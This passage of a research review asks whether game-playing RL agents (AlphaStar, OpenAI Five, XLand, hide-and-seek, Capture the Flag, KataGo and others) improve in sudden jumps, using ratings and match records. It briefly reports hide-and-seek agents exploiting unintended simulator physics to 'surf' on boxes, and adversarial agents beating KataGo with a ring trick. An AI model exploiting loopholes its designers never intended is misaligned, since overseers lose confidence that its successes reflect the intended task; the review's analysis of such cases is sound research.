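The rise on this one task is a strong candidate for a capability jump. However, it followed a deliberate switch from practising a huge range of tasks to practising only this one. The comparison also gives scores only from before and after training, so it doesn't show how the score rose during the half hour.

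The size of the overall gain depends on how it is averaged. Mean reward roughly doubled, but Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340%. Both figures can be right, because a task on which the reward goes from 10 to 200 points adds little to the mean reward but counts as an improvement of 1,900%.

### Why a smooth task space favours gradual progress

DeepMind designed XLand so that small changes to a task would usually change its difficulty only slightly. An agent could then move from tasks it had mastered to slightly harder ones.

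Stooke and colleagues define a game's "exploration difficulty" as the share of possible situations in which no player earns reward. Suppose only two facts matter, whether an agent is holding a sphere and whether it is near a pyramid, so there are four possible situations. Two of them satisfy the goal "hold the sphere", so its difficulty is 1/2. Only one satisfies "hold the sphere and be near the pyramid", so its difficulty is 3/4. The two goals give different rewards in one of the four situations, so the distance between them is 1/4, and their difficulty also differs by 1/4.

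With one player, the difference in difficulty cannot exceed the distance. The paper states the same limit for any number of players, but the limit should be multiplied by the number of players, because the distance is an average over them. Even with this correction, a small enough change to a game has a small effect on this kind of difficulty.

The researchers also made sequences of worlds that changed gradually. They began with an open room where an agent had to find an object, then repeatedly made small changes to the worlds. They kept a new world if the agent succeeded at least once in 100 attempts but in fewer than half. As the agent improved, the worlds they kept came to have longer routes, forks and narrow paths.

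The guarantee has an important gap, since a space that is smooth on average can still contain small changes that make a task much harder. Exploration difficulty treats all combinations of facts as equally common, but some are physically far harder to bring about. The puzzle with three cubes has a simple goal, yet very few arrangements of the cubes satisfy it. Similarly, removing one ramp from a world changes a single tile but can turn an easy walk into a construction problem that the agent almost never solves.

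The size of the test set also smooths the results. A single combination of a world and a game makes up only 0.06% of it, so an agent could suddenly master that combination without a visible change in participation. A jump would show only if many tasks depended on the same new skill. XLand's scores are therefore good evidence about broad ability but not about how suddenly individual skills appear.

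### How large an advance was XLand?

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest on AI safety, highlighted the XLand paper. DeepMind contrasted the new agents with AlphaZero, which had to train separately on each game it played.

Much of the online debate about XLand in 2021 was over whether it was an early sign of general ability in agents, as OpenAI's first GPT models had been for language. *Proposal*, a plan for research on how reinforcement learning generalizes with scale, calls the comparison reasonable in one respect, because both projects showed that enough computing power could produce fairly general abilities in their fields. But it says XLand is unlikely to have the same immediate economic effect as language models.

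Sceptics pointed out that the simulated physics never changed and that every goal was a simple logical combination of relations from a small set, so a game could be new to an agent without involving a new kind of world. Supporters were more impressed that a single network could apply general behaviours, such as trying things until something worked, to so many different tasks.

XLand's scores can't show whether its agents were a sudden advance over earlier systems. DeepMind created the tasks and the scoring method for this project, so there were no scores from earlier agents to establish a trend.

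## Matches against people

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also played people, whose skill doesn't depend on how DeepMind or OpenAI trained its agents. These matches give a rough idea of how strong an agent was at the time, and some exposed weaknesses that the agent's training opponents had missed. They are less useful for finding capability jumps, because each system faced strong players on only a few dates. People also learn from one game to the next, so an agent's results can get worse even if the agent hasn't changed.

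### AlphaStar on the public ladder

In 2019, DeepMind tested agents from three stages of AlphaStar's training on StarCraft II's European ladder, the public online rankings.

| Stage of training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 30 | Average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players |
| Day 27 | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Day 44 | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; above 99.8% of players |

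Vinyals and colleagues put the number of ranked players at about 90,000. Roughly 14,400 of them therefore ranked above the imitation-trained agents, 450 above the agents from day 27, and 180 above the final ones. AlphaStar passed nearly 14,000 players in the first 27 days and about 270 in the next 17. The players left to pass after day 27 were far fewer and much stronger, so the smaller number doesn't show that learning slowed down.

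The agents gained an average of about 2,350 rating points over the run, or 53 a day. Three test dates are too few to show whether the gain was steady. The table could look the same if AlphaStar had gained 1,000 points in a single weekend during the second week and less at other times. DeepMind's ratings of the copies it saved throughout the run are much better evidence.

The middle test probably understates how good the agents were on day 27. DeepMind stopped it while the ratings were still rising, because players had identified AlphaStar's accounts after 50 games. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, the players had noticed three accounts with the same number of games played over a similar period. For the final test, DeepMind switched accounts regularly.

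The gaps between tests matter more than the small number of games. By Blizzard's formula, a rating based on 30 games has a standard error of about 130 points, which is two or three days of progress at AlphaStar's average pace.

### Crossing the human range

An agent can overtake nearly all human players quickly without learning any faster than before. The gap between beginners and champions is large by human standards, but an agent that starts from random play may cross it in a small part of its training.

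In six weeks, Rerun went from random play to a higher rating than the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions, even though its progress was slowing for most of that time.

OpenAI's earlier bot for one-on-one Dota 2 also improved quickly. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) compares it with human players, using the game's own ratings:

| Date in 2017 | Result | Opponent's rating |
|---|---|---|
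| Early June | Beat a tester | 1,500 (above 15% of players) |
| 30 June | Won most games against a tester | 3,000 (above 58%) |
| 8 July | Barely won its first game against a semi-professional | 7,500 (above 99.99%) |
| 7 August | Beat two professionals and a former one | 6,200 to 8,900 |
| 9 August | Beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0 | 10,000 |
| 10 August | Beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0 | 8,300 |
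| 11 August | Beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 | 7,300 |

The rise in the opponents' ratings isn't good evidence of a jump in capability. The ratings rose by 1,500 points in most of June and by 4,500 in the following eight days, but winning most games against one player is a very different achievement from barely getting a first win against another. The ratings also don't closely match skill at one-on-one play. Sumail's was well below Arteezy's, although OpenAI considered Sumail the best one-on-one player.

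OpenAI's chart of the bot's TrueSkill rating, calculated from games between bots, is close to a straight line. It shows the best bot the project had at each date rather than a single agent as it learned, and the gains came from new inputs, better algorithms and more computing power as well as from learning.

Sumail's games show that a short series can be misleading. After losing 6–0 to the newest bot, he played the previous day's version and won two of three games. OpenAI had raised the bot's rating by only about three points between the two versions. Luck may explain part of the difference in results, and Sumail had also just had six games to learn how the bot played.

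### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI Five's record against strong teams changed much more sharply than its rating. Berner and colleagues list these matches from the main training run:

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and "Chinese Legends" | 0 | 2 |
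| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

The two defeats in late August came at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. Excluding games against the commentators, OpenAI Five won one of five games in August and all twelve from October onwards.

A steady rise in rating could have produced this record. Suppose all the teams played at a rating of 226, and OpenAI Five's rating rose in a straight line from about 224 in late August to 254 in April. By the formula used earlier for Rerun, its chance of winning a game would have been 42% in August, 64% in October, 96% in January, 97% in February and over 99% in April. It would have had about a 30% chance of winning at most one of the five August games, and about a 20% chance of winning all twelve later ones. If it improved faster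 in the autumn than in the spring, it would have been more likely to win all twelve.

The opponents and conditions also varied. Teams chose their heroes in some games and had preset line-ups in others. In the game that the commentators won, the audience chose the heroes. Nobody tested the agent against a listed team in September, so the results can't show whether it improved suddenly that month.

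The lengths of the games provide some evidence of a change in strategy. In August, OpenAI Five's wins took between 17 and 25 minutes, and its losses between 35 and 53. In October, two of its three wins against Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes. These long wins fit the observers' reports that it learned to avoid fights and collect resources when it was behind. But Team Lithium may have been easier to beat late in the game than the August opponents.

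In April 2019, OpenAI said that OpenAI Five had beaten OG, after losing at The International, mainly because it had trained with eight times as much computation. That is three doublings, so the gain of about 30 points averages 10 points per doubling. This is only a rough figure, since the engineers also changed the network and the game in that period.

Agents that quickly reached a high human level didn't always reach the top level soon afterwards. OpenAI spent several weeks training OpenAI Five with up to 25 heroes instead of 17. The new heroes reached a rating of about 5,000, higher than roughly 95% of players, but weren't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG.

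### AlphaStar's eleven games against two professionals

AlphaStar's first victories over professionals seemed sudden partly because DeepMind kept them secret. Korzekwa (2019) gives the dates in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. On 3 November 2018, Oriol Vinyals showed videos of AlphaStar learning to beat the game's hardest built-in opponent, and said it was too early for a public match. AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December and Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 a week later, but DeepMind didn't announce the results until 24 January 2019.

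AlphaStar had the easier conditions described earlier, and Wünsch played Protoss, which isn't his usual race. The looser speed limits let AlphaStar act extremely fast at critical moments. Korzekwa found that in every game AlphaStar won against Komincz, it acted at a rate of nearly 500 actions per minute or more for at least one five-second period. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 during combat, and one won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215.

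DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and credited AlphaStar's wins to better decisions. But averages are a poor comparison because people often repeat commands that have no effect. Komincz's fastest bursts came early in a game, when he switched between groups of units without giving them new orders. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this is harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

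The later ladder results suggest that the conditions made a large difference. An earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten Wünsch in all five games, but the finished Protoss agent, which played under stricter conditions, was rated 6,275, slightly below his 6,334. By Blizzard's formula, it would have won about 46% of games against a player with his rating.

On 24 January, Komincz beat a new version that had to use a camera. He harassed its base with raids, and it handled its units so badly in response that he could exploit the mistake. Korzekwa considers three explanations:

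- The agent couldn't cope with the camera. It seemed less able than earlier agents to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army.
- It hadn't trained for long enough. It had only seven days of training, about as much as the agents that beat Wünsch. In training, those agents had lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat Komincz.
- All the agents had obvious weaknesses, and by the sixth game Komincz had worked out how to use them.

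Korzekwa thinks the first two were the main causes but can't rule out the third. In the earlier matches, DeepMind chose a different agent from the league's Nash mixture for each game, which made it hard for a player to exploit a weakness spotted in a previous game. DeepMind could have tested whether the camera was a cause by letting Komincz play the earlier agents again and try the same raids.

### How people beat the agents

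The 2017 bot beat top professionals but still had weaknesses. Its first loss that week was to the professional Pajkatt, who bought a healing item called a magic wand unusually early and lured the bot into a fight. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the item to the bot's training games.

OpenAI then let people at The International 2017 try to beat the bot in any way they could. They played over 1,000 games, and the successful attempts fell into three groups:

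- Some players drew the bot's computer-controlled soldiers away as soon as they appeared. Dozens of soldiers ended up chasing the player around the map, and the bot eventually lost its defensive tower.
- Some bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start. This gave them an early kill, and they needed only one more to win.
- Some expert players killed the bot at the very beginning by landing three to five powerful spells in quick succession.

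The third method took great skill, but the first two worked mainly because the bot had little experience of the situations they created. A person who discovered one of these methods could go from losing every game to winning regularly, while the bot's rating against other bots stayed the same. Human opponents can therefore shift strategy too, and an agent's results against them may change abruptly without any further training.

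People found it much harder to learn AlphaStar's weaknesses on the ladder. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so most opponents didn't know they were facing a program and couldn't deliberately play it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that results under these conditions don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games.

Players nevertheless found mistakes when they watched recordings of games they believed AlphaStar had played. Korzekwa reports that it sometimes trapped itself in its own base with buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks, and kept using a strategy that wasn't working. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had seen it blow up its own units with an ability that damages everything in an area. Skilled people rarely make these errors, which suggest that AlphaStar was much better at some parts of the game than others,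 despite its high rating.

OpenAI tested exploitability more directly by letting anyone play the finished OpenAI Five in the Arena, an online event held over four days in April 2019. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot and wanted to see whether they could also beat the team version. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

The headline figure includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. People often left when they were losing, or before the game began because they disliked the choice of heroes. Excluding all abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

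Twenty-nine teams accounted for those 42 losses, so at least 13 of the losses were to a team that had already won once. Arena teams played only about two games each on average, and luck alone would rarely have produced so many repeat wins. The repeat winners probably either were exceptionally strong or had found an approach that worked more than once, but the published totals don't show which. The Arena is good evidence that ordinary players couldn't easily beat OpenAI Five, but weaker evidence about professionals who had weeks to prepare.

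Dave Churchill, the AI researcher who thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies, told Scientific American that it was the strongest program yet for any StarCraft game, but nowhere near world-champion level. DeepMind considered its benchmark met and said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. After the first professional matches, it had argued that league training finds the strategies that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". The ladder results support the claim that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, but they don't resolve Churchill's concern about unfamiliar strategies.

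AlphaStar later beat Serral, then the top player, in a best-of-five match. The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* cites AlphaStar as an example of a program that can beat the best people in normal play but still loses to exploitative strategies. It treats this as a separate stage of progress and reserves the highest stage for programs such as chess engines, which people can't beat even with strategies designed to exploit their weaknesses.

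### What people inferred about AI progress

OpenAI concluded from its 2017 bot that self-play can "catapult" a system from far below human level to superhuman, given enough computing power. By OpenAI's account, the bot went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating the top professionals within a month. This claim is about how quickly a system crosses the range of human skill. It doesn't require a capability jump, so it is compatible with the nearly straight line on OpenAI's own rating chart.

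AI Impacts studied the same question over the whole history of each field and found much longer periods. By its estimates, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and more than 30 in Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates about 21 years from beginner to high professional level. AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for draughts, but only three years for programs that label photographs to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's.

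The AI Impacts figures are the years between the first program that could beat a beginner and the first that could beat a top player, whoever built them, whereas OpenAI was describing a few weeks of work on one bot. A field can take decades to find a method that works, and a single training run may then cover the same range in weeks.

The StarCraft estimate is also uncertain at both ends. Korzekwa (2020) starts it in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and ends it with AlphaStar's win over Komincz, so it starts with the original StarCraft and ends with StarCraft II. AI Impacts takes the win to mean that AlphaStar had reached a broadly professional level, not that it was generally stronger than Komincz.

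Averaging over 21 years can also hide a late jump in ability. Vinyals and colleagues report that no StarCraft program before AlphaStar had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player. If that is right, most of the progress through the human range came at the very end of that period. This is a better argument for an abrupt advance than AlphaStar's own training curve, because it compares AlphaStar with earlier systems.

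People's expectations are another way to judge how abrupt the advance was. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he hadn't expected such strong play for perhaps another couple of years. Korzekwa's informal survey in early 2019 found less surprise. Of 20 people who gave usable answers, eight had expected AlphaStar's level of play at around that time, seven had expected it later, one earlier, and four had no expectation. On average, they had expected it about nine months later than it happened. The sample was small and mostly Korzekwa's friends and colleagues, and some may have changed their forecasts after DeepMind announced the project in 2016.

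Canaan and colleagues (2019) argue that AI systems differ too much from one another, and from people, for any game to compare them fairly. In their view, a system could be meaningfully "human-level" only if its body, mind and social setting were very close to a human's. It is also hard to measure how long AI took to cross the human range, because researchers tested some programs only against experts. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to measure this for more tasks, changed its aim partly for that reason.

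Others asked whether the wins showed progress towards general intelligence. A 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, calls AlphaStar a real advance in reinforcement learning (RL) but argues that it does hardly any strategic thinking. According to the post, AlphaStar carries out a few good plans very well without reacting much to its opponent. It can't reason that a move would invite a certain reply, so the league has to produce an agent that makes that reply before the others learn to avoid the move.

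For example, the post says AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a Zerg player who prepares for a long game, which made them weaker against human Zerg players. Zerg had the lowest of AlphaStar's three final ratings, which fits this account, but a low rating could have many other causes.

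One person replied to the post that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually produce, though perhaps only after a great deal of training. The post also suggested that DeepMind was giving up on beating the very best players. Its author withdrew that claim after the win over Serral but stood by the argument about causal reasoning.

OpenAI began the Dota 2 project believing it would need new algorithmic ideas, such as planning at several levels at once, but found that it mainly needed to scale up existing methods. It acknowledged that this took an amount of experience that would be impractical to gather outside a game or simulation. OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it beat OG.

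Korzekwa concludes that either AI can now plan ahead, balance competing priorities and develop tactics that work, or StarCraft II requires less of these abilities than it seemed to. Winning matches can't show which is true, because a program could win either by planning well or by having practised enough good responses. Games against people who deliberately try unfamiliar strategies would help to distinguish these explanations.

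## Comparable experiments in other games and since

Nobody has repeated AlphaStar's 44-day league or OpenAI Five's ten-month run under identical conditions, so it is hard to tell which changes in the agents' play would happen again. Smaller experiments are easier to repeat, and in some, researchers recorded behaviour more directly than DeepMind and OpenAI did in the large projects.

### Hide-and-seek

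In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Each game began with a preparation phase in which the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so. The agents learned with the same algorithm and infrastructure as OpenAI Five.

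*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes six strategies that appeared one after another, most in response to the one before.

| New strategy | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the shelter walls | About 100 million |
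| Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

A seeker surfs by climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box, grabbing it and moving. The simulator let agents push themselves even when they weren't on the floor, so the box travelled with the seeker. OpenAI hadn't known that its environment allowed some of these strategies.

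The intervals between strategies varied widely. With the default settings, the agents took 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy, at about 3.9 million episodes an hour. At that pace, the seekers began using ramps about 19 hours after the first shelters appeared, and the hiders responded in less than three hours. The seekers learned to surf nearly three days later.

The mechanisms described earlier could explain these differences. When ramps became a threat, the hiders already knew how to move and lock boxes, so they only had to do the same with ramps. A seeker must complete several correct steps before a ramp helps it, and surfing takes even more, so random exploration would rarely produce either.

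The episode counts are better evidence of the order of the strategies than of the speed of any one change. The rounded intervals add up to 110 million episodes before the ramp defence appeared, but Baker and colleagues also give a figure of 132.3 million for the default model. The gap of 22.3 million is more than twice the 10 million episodes the hiders supposedly needed to respond to the ramps.

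Baker and colleagues also charted how far agents had moved the boxes and ramps, and how many they had locked, by the end of the preparation phase and by the end of the game. These measurements track a strategy more directly than AlphaStar's unit counts did, because hiders have to lock the ramps to defend against them. The charts show three separate training runs as well as their average. The separate curves matter because averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. If three runs each take 2 million episodes to adopt a strategy, but start at 90, 100 and 110 million, the average takes 22 million episodes to change.

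The hide-and-seek agents clearly shifted strategy, but their reward can't show whether these shifts were also capability jumps. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the hiders' reward fell even though they were hiding as well as before. OpenAI also tested whether the agents' skills helped them learn other tasks. They did better than the comparison agents on many tasks, but not dramatically. Agents that could place boxes precisely to build a shelter couldn't readily use that skill elsewhere.

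OpenAI repeated the training with different batch sizes (the amount of play the network learns from in each update). With batches of 32,000 or more, agents needed a similar number of episodes to reach the ramp defence, but larger batches took much less time. The same change would therefore look more abrupt plotted against hours than against episodes. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, agents did not reach the ramp defence in the episodes allowed, but might have done so later.

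The sequence also depended on variety in the training worlds. When Baker and colleagues randomized the worlds less, fewer of the six strategies appeared. Sometimes the agents learned simpler ones, such as running away while using a box as a shield.

### Capture the Flag

The hide-and-seek work has a good record of the agents' behaviour but no rating curve to compare it with. DeepMind's earlier work on Capture the Flag has both. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players try to take each other's flag and bring it home, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base. Each game took place on a newly generated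 map, and the agents saw only the pixels on their own screens.

Thirty agents trained in parallel and served as one another's teammates and opponents. The system favoured matches between players of similar skill, so that the result was usually uncertain. Each agent had its own internal reward, a set of weights for events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Weaker agents copied the parameters and reward weights of stronger ones, and the system then randomly changed a few of the reward weights and training settings.

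As in XLand, copying could cause sudden jumps in an individual agent's rating. The threshold for copying was a 70% chance that two copies of the stronger agent would beat two copies of the weaker one. A team's rating was the sum of its members' Elo ratings, so at that threshold the stronger agent would be rated about 74 points above the weaker one, and the weaker agent would gain those points at once by copying it.

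The overall curve shows no such steps. In *Capture the Flag*, the agents' rating rose steadily over 450,000 games, from about 500 points, the level of a random player, to nearly 1,600 (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). It passed the average human level after about 100,000 games and the level of strong players after about 180,000, so the agents went from average to strong in less than a fifth of the run. These ratings come from separate evaluation matches between saved agents, scripted bots and people.

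Meanwhile, the agents' behaviour changed repeatedly. Jaderberg and colleagues cut the games into two-second segments and used a program to sort them into 32 types of behaviour, without defining the types in advance. They then counted how often each type occurred at different points in training.

- Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear became common early on.
- Following a teammate became very common midway through training, then mostly disappeared.
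- Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

The return to defence coincided with a change in the agents' internal rewards. Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled. Some of the change in strategy may therefore have come from selection among reward weights, rather than from agents finding better ways to earn the same reward.

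The agents behaved most like people after 200,000 games, soon after their rating had passed that of strong human players. They then kept getting stronger, but their play became less like people's.

Tests of the agents' internal memory give another reason for caution about sudden changes. After 45,000 games, the network already contained information about whether a teammate was holding the flag, spread over many of its units. By around 200,000 games, a single unit represented it. Someone who watched only that unit might wrongly conclude that the information had just appeared in the network.

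Jaderberg and colleagues divide the run into three phases but don't measure how quickly any behaviour spread from one phase to the next. The thirty agents trained together, as AlphaStar's three main agents did, so they don't count as independent repeats.

### StarCraft leagues on smaller budgets

Several teams have rebuilt AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. Their results suggest that the main agents' gradual changes in strategy depended on having enough good opponents.

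Han and colleagues, at Tencent, first tried to copy AlphaStar's design for Zerg-versus-Zerg games, using a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The league learned from about a thirtieth as many steps per second as AlphaStar's. The main agent got stronger, but in several repeats it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling rush or the Roach push. The league as a whole also used few unit types.

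These repeats show that the same design can lead to different strategies. Han and colleagues don't say how many repeats they ran, how often the agent settled on each attack or how quickly it abandoned its other strategies.

Tencent's researchers blame the collapse on too little exploration. AlphaStar's exploiters could restart from the imitation-trained network and become competitive within a day or two. At Tencent's training speed, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days per attempt. Shorter attempts left the exploiters too weak to threaten the main agent, increasingly so as it improved.

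TStarBot-X, the program that Han and colleagues eventually built, started some exploiters from one of six networks that the team had trained on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. Such an opponent is weak enough for the main agent to learn from but strong enough to be worth improving. This makes sudden shocks less likely than adding a series of very strong exploiters with similar strategies, which had caused trouble in the team's earlier trials.

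In a seven-day comparison, the new exploiters used a wider range of units than the exploiters in the copied league, and the main agents became stronger and harder to exploit. The league as a whole improved only slightly. Each new exploiter had half the hardware of an exploiter in the copied league, so extra computation for individual exploiters can't explain the main agents' gain.

TStarBot-X's full run lasted 57 days. Han and colleagues rated copies saved about a day apart and found that the main agent improved consistently. On day 42, they added a penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of a game, for departing from the choices of a copy of the agent saved about 12 hours earlier. The rating then began to rise much faster. In seven-day runs, agents trained with the penalty also did better than those trained without it, so the penalty probably caused much of the acceleration.

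A rule that discouraged rapid changes in the agent's opening play seems to have made the agent improve faster. This large change in its rate of improvement has a known date and a likely cause, much like the changes that OpenAI's engineers produced in OpenAI Five.

In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) describe a program that played Terran and had several main agents instead of one. They branched new main agents and exploiters off existing agents, so the new ones kept skills that a reset would have erased. Each SCC agent learned from about 800 steps per second and experienced 30 years of play, compared with 50,000 steps per second and 200 years for AlphaStar.

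SCC won all its test matches against players from the middling Diamond division up to Grandmaster, and beat two top professionals 2–0 each. Players said it used some strategies rarely seen in human games. But Huang and colleagues note that SCC had no limit on its speed and acted much faster than people. Its wins are therefore weaker evidence of good strategy than AlphaStar's results under stricter limits.

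ROA-Star, which Huang and colleagues built at Tencent, had two new kinds of exploiter. One started from the current main agent and practised a building plan that the main agent already often won with, to find flaws in how the main agent controlled its units. The other started from the imitation-trained network and practised a plan that the main agent still carried out badly. Each exploiter kept its plan until its next reset so it could focus on one line of attack.

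The table sets ROA-Star's results after ten days, against players from both leagues, beside those given earlier for the rebuilt AlphaStar league.

| Main agent | Average win rate | Win rate against its hardest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84% | 44% |

The new training raised the average win rate by 14 percentage points and the worst result by 43. ROA-Star's main agent also had a higher Elo rating than its rival throughout the ten days, so its advantage didn't come from a single late jump.

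Besides using different exploiters from AlphaStar, ROA-Star predicted what an opponent was building and earned a reward for scouting that improved those predictions. In a five-day test, Huang and colleagues added only the prediction and scouting reward to the rebuilt AlphaStar, then played it against four opponents that each used a fixed strategy. The win rate against an attack with Stalkers rose from 22% to 52%, but against the other three it rose by only 6 to 10 percentage points. This suggests that the agent mainly learned to counter one strategy, with a smaller general improvement.

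The 50-day version of ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals and won 32 of the 60. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played and tried other strategies.

Other researchers have also found that exploiters struggle late in training. *Minimax Exploiter* (Nowrouzezahrai and co-authors, 2023) describes the time exploiters need to find a counter-strategy as a bottleneck. Its exploiter learned faster than standard ones in simple games and in a full league for the commercial fighting game For Honor. This supports the earlier suspicion that the ratings of AlphaStar's main exploiters fell partly because they had too little time.

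Training in a large league doesn't guarantee that the main agent will play in varied ways. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its Zerg agent relied on the same four types, Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens, in every game against another Zerg player. It used other units only against Terran and Protoss. The human opponents may have influenced these choices, but the finding suggests that AlphaStar's variety came partly from training all three races together.

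### Attackers against a Go program

KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned through self-play, is far stronger than any person at normal play. Its training had no exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league. In 2022, researchers trained another program specifically to beat KataGo and found a serious weakness.

The attack tricks KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it can no longer save the stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack works even when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions for each move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

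The attacker is a poor Go player by ordinary standards, and human amateurs can beat it. The results therefore form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. This doesn't fit the idealized version of the spinning-top hypothesis, in which a player beats everyone in the layers below. A very strong program can lose to a weak opponent that it would almost never meet in self-play.

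The attack on KataGo also shows that a smooth rating curve can miss a serious weakness. KataGo's parameters and its strength against ordinary opponents didn't change when researchers found the attack, but KataGo did very badly against one particular opponent.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues took an attacker from May 2023 and trained it further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It won 65% of games when KataGo could examine 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attacker and another one to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained a third ring attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo could examine 65,536 positions per move.

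The later attacker used a larger, more oblong ring. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular forms of the attack but not the general rule, although people find these positions easy to defend. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the extra training made attacks harder and may have reduced their variety. The fall from 65% to 56% doesn't measure that effect, because KataGo also examined 16 times as many positions in the second test.

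This exchange resembles a very slow version of AlphaStar's league, with months between a new exploiter and the response to it. KataGo's case suggests that an agent that has adapted to one exploiter may still be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

### Self-play and sudden gains in language models

Researchers have recently begun to train language models through self-play too. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays two-player zero-sum text games against copies of itself. The result of each game is the reward, so nobody has to write training problems or grade answers.

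Training against fixed opponents failed, while self-play kept improving the models. Models of several designs also got better at reasoning outside the games.

The evidence for transfer to other tasks helps show whether a model is learning something general, but it doesn't directly show whether the model improves in jumps. *SPIRAL* describes improvement under self-play as continuous. To measure how smooth the improvement is, researchers would have to save copies of the model at short intervals during training and test them all on the same problems.

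The clearest reports of abrupt gains in language models come from reinforcement learning without opponents. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs and measured how often a program passed every test. This rate stayed low for a long time, then rose abruptly and levelled off. It could collapse with further training.

The same pattern appeared in a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The tasks included Manufactoria puzzles and writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The pattern is therefore not limited to one model or task, but testing several models doesn't show how much the timing of the jump would vary if one training run were repeated many times.

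"Grokking" originally meant that a network masters its training examples early but does well on new examples only much later. Here, the sudden rise is in performance on the training problems themselves. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the choice of measure can often explain why the original kind of grokking looks so striking. The full-pass rate raises the same concern, because it counts a program that passes nine tests out of ten as a failure.

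But the learning process could also produce a real acceleration. Suppose a training method compares 16 attempts at each problem and learns only when some succeed and others fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, fewer than 2% of these groups of 16 contain a success, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. At a 10% chance, more than 80% contain one. This is similar to the slow take-up of a rare strategy in games. A chart of the average share of tests passed would help distinguish between the two explanations, because it would show whether the programs were getting better during the plateau.

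### Repeats and records compared

| Experiment | Repeated runs | Record of behaviour | Record of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Three, shown separately | Objects moved and locked throughout training | Reward against current opponents |
| Capture the Flag | One population of 30 linked agents | 32 types of behaviour throughout training | Elo in separate matches |
| TStarBot-X | Several of the copied league, one of the full run | Units built near the end of training | Elo of copies about a day apart |
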